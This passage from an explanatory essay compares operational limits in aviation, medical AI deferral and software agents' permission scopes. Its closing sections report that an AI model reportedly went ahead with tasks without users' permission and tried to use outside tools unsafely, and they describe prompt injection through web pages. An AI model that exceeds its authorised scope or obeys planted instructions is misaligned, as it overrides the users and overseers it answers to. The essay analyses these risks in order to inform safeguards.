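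| Software agents | Permission scope | The user | Unlimited at an approval prompt, possibly under a second without one | One company's usage records |

### Two domains for one aircraft system

A March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out how the agency expects developers to limit machine learning. It uses two terms where the car industry uses one. The *operational domain* describes the conditions, including weather and geography, in which the whole system should work. The *operational design domain* describes the same conditions in finer detail, but only for the component that contains the machine-learning model.

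A hypothetical air taxi uses a camera to detect people on the landing pad. Its operational domain might be daylight landings at approved sites in no more than light rain. The ODD of the model that analyses the camera's images might add limits on the camera's angle, the image's brightness and the smallest number of pixels a person can occupy. A pilot could check the conditions for landing by looking out of the window, but only software could check most of the limits added for the model.

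A machine-learning model needs a detailed operational design domain (ODD) because it learned from examples. Developers use the ODD to decide which training data to collect, and later to monitor the data the model receives in flight. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this approach with the one used for self-driving cars, where developers build the ODD from driving scenarios. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting, weather and a permitted area as possible parameters. One of their examples allows operation only between 10 am and 2 pm. They also call for a check during operation that conditions match those in the training data, since a model trained only on midday images may perform poorly at dusk, even in clear weather.

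EASA's guidelines also require developers to prove that their testing covers the whole ODD, with no critical gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). If the air taxi's ODD has eight parameters and the developer divides each into five ranges, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations to cover. Two more parameters raise that to almost 10 million. Developers can exclude combinations that never occur, such as snow on a hot day, because EASA lets them make the range of one parameter depend on another.

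Complete coverage would show that the developer had looked for failures everywhere in the domain, but the model could still occasionally miss a person on the pad. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's guidance gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its machine-learning part.

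Monitoring more parameters in flight can produce more false alerts. Suppose software checks the eight parameters separately, and each check wrongly reports an exit from the ODD on 1% of landings. If the errors are independent, about 8% of landings (1 − 0.99⁸) will produce at least one false alert. A crew could learn to dismiss these alerts, as drivers can.

### What a trained crew changes

EASA's automation levels differ from SAE's. At EASA's Level 1, the system assists a person, who acts. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but the person oversees it, can override it at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or plays no part. An EASA Level 3 system may therefore have no human fallback, while an SAE Level 3 car depends on one.

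EASA also requires each task to be assigned to either the person or the system, not both. In its example, the system manages speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. This is the opposite of haptic shared control, and it makes responsibility easier to trace. However, it does not ensure that one of them is always handling the task. In the Asiana crash, the captain thought the autothrottle was managing the speed, but neither the autothrottle nor the crew was.

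The rule is harder to follow when the division of tasks can change during operation. In what EASA calls cooperation, the designers fix in advance who does what. In collaboration, the pilot and the system can reallocate tasks in real time, so the pilot has to keep track of changes that no procedure specifies. Collaboration may therefore bring back some of the mode confusion that a fixed allocation would prevent.

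Pilots have advantages over drivers. They rehearse failures in simulators, which is closer to the practice that helped drivers in Ebadi's experiment than to reading a manual. Airliners also normally carry two pilots, with one assigned to monitor the other. If each independently noticed 80% of failures, together they would notice 96%, but two pilots reading the same instruments are not independent, and each may assume that the other is checking.

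Pilots often have time to work out what the automation is doing, but they may not when the aircraft is close to the ground. An aircraft at 10,000 metres that began to sink at 10 metres per second would take almost 17 minutes to reach sea level. On a normal approach, an aircraft 150 metres above the runway and descending at 4 metres per second reaches the ground in less than 40 seconds.

The research on attention and mode confusion applies to aviation because much of it started there, and trained crews can still become complacent. The idea that a precisely written ODD would change how well pilots monitor automation is based only on an analogy with driving.

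In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) warned that people may trust AI too much or too little and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask applicants what a system should *not* be used for, and whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The second question would also be useful to ask companies that sell Level 2 cars.

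For now, the guidance mostly concerns less critical functions. In the 2024 paper, EASA planned at first to exclude machine learning from the parts of an aircraft that need the two highest levels of assurance, and to accept only models that stop learning before approval. It described its objectives as a first set, not definitive requirements. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A June 2026 draft (EASA, 2026) extends the concept paper to Level 3, including operations where the person is remote or absent. The comment period ended on 12 August.

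### Intended use and uncertain cases in medicine

Companies that sell medical software state the software's intended use, which typically covers what it looks for, which patients it is for, and who should use it. Suppose a program marks possible pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays for radiologists to review. The restriction to adults is a condition limit, so a child's X-ray is outside the intended use. If the program misses a faint pneumonia in an adult, that is a performance limit. If the hospital expects a radiologist to read every image, a radiologist who opens only the marked ones is not following the division of responsibility.

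As with cars, the limit on a medical imaging program may be stated or enforced. If the program isn't intended for children, the company could say so in the instructions and rely on the hospital to follow them, or the program could reject any image from a patient under 18.

Some systems add a second kind of limit by *deferring*, which means passing a case to a person when the system is likely to be wrong. A simple version gives each image a score *m* between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show the disease, and defers whenever

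*θ*₁ ≤ *m* ≤ *θ*₂.

With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, the system would classify a case scoring 0.95 as diseased and a case scoring 0.1 as healthy, and would send a case scoring 0.5 to a doctor. The designer picks the thresholds that give the best accuracy without sending staff more cases than they can handle.

A system that defers when its score is uncertain can still give confident scores to cases outside its intended use. A program intended for adults may give a child's X-ray a score of 0.95 even though it was never trained on children's X-rays, yet defer on an adult's X-ray because the score is 0.5. A hospital that relied on deferral alone could therefore fail to catch the cases that the intended-use statement was meant to exclude.

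A radiologist usually has time to think about a case that an automated system defers, and can study the image for several minutes, ask a colleague or order another scan. Hospitals are more often short of staff than of time for a single case. If a hospital's system reads 1,000 images a day and defers 1% of them, a doctor who spends five minutes on each deferred image needs 50 minutes to clear them. If the system defers 10%, the work takes more than eight hours, and the doctor may start to hurry.

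### How the wording of a deferral changes accuracy

When a machine passes some cases to people, designers often estimate the team's accuracy from decisions that people made on their own. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether people decide differently when they know that a machine has passed them the case. Participants judged whether an animal was present in photos from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which can be difficult when the animal is distant or camouflaged.

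The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photos that the system had deferred. Each photo came with one of four messages, and each person saw every message 20 times. The participants did not know that the system had deferred all 80 photos. The researchers chose the photos so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

| Message with the photo | Human accuracy |
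|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56.5% |
| Both | About 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.)

Telling people only that the AI had deferred produced the best results. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message to mean that the photo was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people looked at the photos.

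The AI's predictions did harm because people followed them when they were wrong. When the model was right, seeing its prediction without a deferral notice raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. When the model was wrong, seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. People already tended to agree with the model on the photos it got right, so its predictions could help less there. People were also more easily swayed when they felt unsure.

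These figures allow a rough estimate of when a prediction would be worth showing. If the model is right on a share *q* of the deferred cases, showing its prediction changes human accuracy by

5.1*q* − 8.7(1 − *q*)

percentage points, which is positive only when *q* is above 63%. In the full set of photos that the system deferred, before the researchers selected any for the experiment, the model was right 57.7% of the time. Showing the prediction would then have cost about 0.7 points. The estimate assumes that the two effects stay the same size, but it suggests that the better a system is at deferring only what it cannot do, the less its opinion on those cases is worth.

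The person who handles the deferred cases gets the hardest ones, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of all the photos correctly, but the participants labelled only 58.4% of the deferred photos correctly when they saw no message. The participants had less experience than the volunteers, and their photos were much harder. A designer who assumed that the fallback would be right 96% of the time would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

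Deferral also does not catch mistakes that the system makes confidently. The system deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photos and was right on 97.8% of the rest, which leaves around 3,300 errors that no person would see. Even if people got only 61.9% of the deferred photos right, they would make about 500 errors. In a hospital that used deferral this way, most missed diagnoses would be among the cases that the system never referred to a person.

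Bondi and colleagues say that these particular results are unlikely to hold for every dataset, use or level of expertise. Two experts who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, though the messages affected them somewhat differently. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a handover can matter, but applying it to clinicians is an analogy until someone tests it with them on medical cases.

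More direct evidence shows that doctors can rely on bad advice. Bondi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they received wrong advice. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, although people had written all of it. Distrust of AI evidently does not guarantee that doctors will catch its mistakes. The study tested this part of the parallel with driving, but its participants judged individual cases rather than monitoring a system for hours.

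### What an agent may do

A software agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to edit files, run programs or send messages. Its permission scope is the set of actions it may take. An agent fixing a bug might have permission to edit one folder and run tests, but not to send email or change the live database.

An agent's permission scope is the nearest thing it has to an operational design domain, but it describes what someone has authorised the agent to do rather than where the agent is designed to work. An agent may be allowed to edit a program in a language it handles badly, or forbidden to send an email it could write well. Staying within its permissions therefore does not mean that an agent is doing good work.

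A limit on a software agent can be an instruction, like those in a car owner's manual, or a technical restriction, like Ford's map. A third option is an approval prompt, which pauses the software before an action until the user allows or refuses it. The user has more time to decide than a driver does. If the user has switched on automatic approval, however, the agent may delete the wrong file before anyone sees what it is about to do.

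### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people make this choice when using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action. A "turn" in the table is the period from when the agent starts work until it stops.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
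| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The first row looks like the gradual decline in drivers' attention. The second seems to contradict that pattern, since experienced users intervene more often. Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong.

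That explanation is plausible, but the figures cannot show whether the new way of supervising is as safe. A user who refuses an action at a prompt does not need to interrupt it, so interruptions would probably rise without prompts even if users paid less attention overall. Counts of the harmful actions each group stopped and missed would be more useful. The study of railway signallers had the same gap.

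In 32% of interruptions, users were adding technical information or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Many of these interruptions are a routine part of working with an agent, so a rise in the total is weak evidence that users are catching dangerous mistakes.

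The experienced users may also be unusual. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people supervise difficult work less closely. Among customers who build their own agents on its models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. It estimates that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, or about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. Claude made these classifications, and the researchers could not check them against the underlying records.

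The agent can also stop and ask a question, the closest equivalent to a takeover request. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, a doubt that would also apply to a car that requested takeovers more often on difficult roads.

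All of this is a company's account of its own product. It is useful evidence that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience, but it does not measure complacency because it includes no count of what they should have noticed.

### When everyone clicks "yes"

Approval prompts can fail in the same way as needless takeover requests. Suppose a programmer gets 200 prompts a day and one in 2,000 would cause harm. A harmful prompt will come up about once every two working weeks, and the right answer to all the others is "yes". Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, an article in a security newsletter, cites an approval rate of 93% for agents' permission requests. That rate alone does not show carelessness, since careful people would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

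Software could do some of the checking instead. The independent developer Simon Willison argues that an automatic check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because "confirmation fatigue is real". He also notes that the check in Claude Code's "auto mode" would have missed 11% of the actions it should have stopped. A person approving each action by hand would have to stop 89% of them to do as well, which seems unlikely after a hundred prompts in a day. But users who know that software is checking have even less reason to look, so they may not notice the 11% it misses.

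The parallel between software agents' approval prompts and nuisance alerts in cars is convincing, but it is still an analogy. A fair test would give some users many prompts and others few, include the same harmful actions in both groups' work, and count how many each group refused.

### When the agent leaves its own scope

A car usually leaves its ODD because its surroundings change, such as when the rain gets heavier or the motorway ends, but a software agent may act outside its authorised scope even when its surroundings stay the same. In September 2026, Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described GPT-6.1 Astra going ahead with tasks without users' permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

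Outside events can also push an agent beyond its operational design domain. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Like rain, these instructions come from the agent's surroundings, but a person put them there deliberately and may have designed them to avoid detection.

This difference affects what should check the limit. A Level 3 car can reasonably monitor its own ODD, because a sensor that measures rain has no part in deciding where the car goes. If an agent decides when to ask permission, the same faulty judgement that leads it to exceed its scope may also lead it not to ask. Even an attentive user would then have no prompt to refuse. Separate software that blocks unauthorised actions, whatever the agent decides, avoids this weakness, although someone still has to set the permissions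 correctly.
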